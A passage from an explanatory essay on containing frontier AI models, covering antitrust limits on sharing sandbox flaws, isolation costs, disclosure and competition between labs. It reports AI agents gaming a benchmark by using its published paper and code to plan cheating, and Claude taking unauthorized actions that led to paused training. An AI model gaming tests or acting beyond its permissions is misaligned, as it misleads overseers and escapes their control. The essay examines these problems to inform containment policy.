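The lawsuit concerns a slowdown, which could reduce what customers can buy. A warning about a sandbox flaw doesn't obviously do that, so laboratories have less reason to fear sharing one. Joint rules on when to pause training are harder to distinguish from an agreement to hold back products, so clear official guidance would help most there.

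### Objections: cost, secrecy and competition

Strong isolation takes staff and time away from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned training run of the summer was still on hold when Virtualization Review (2026) reported on the changes in August. Leading companies can spare the staff and time, but a smaller laboratory may have fewer than 150 engineers. If only the richest laboratories can meet a standard, some other projects might shut down, which would leave fewer systems to isolate, or they might ignore the standard.

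Companies can also object that openness helps attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations affected in October, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Published details may also reach AI models. Some of OpenAI's agents had read the paper and code behind the ExploitGym test and used what they learned to plan their cheating. Laboratories could answer this objection by giving full details to affected developers and inspectors immediately, and publishing a general account once the weaknesses are fixed.

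Competition is harder to deal with. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over safeguards. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The dispute was about military use of AI, not containment, but a laboratory that delays a model to strengthen its box runs the same risk of losing the customer to a rival.

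OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training, but neither has stopped training altogether, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic has asked for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which would make the whole industry share the burden of caution. Such a mechanism would have to include developers in China, and no Chinese commitment to one came out of Paris.
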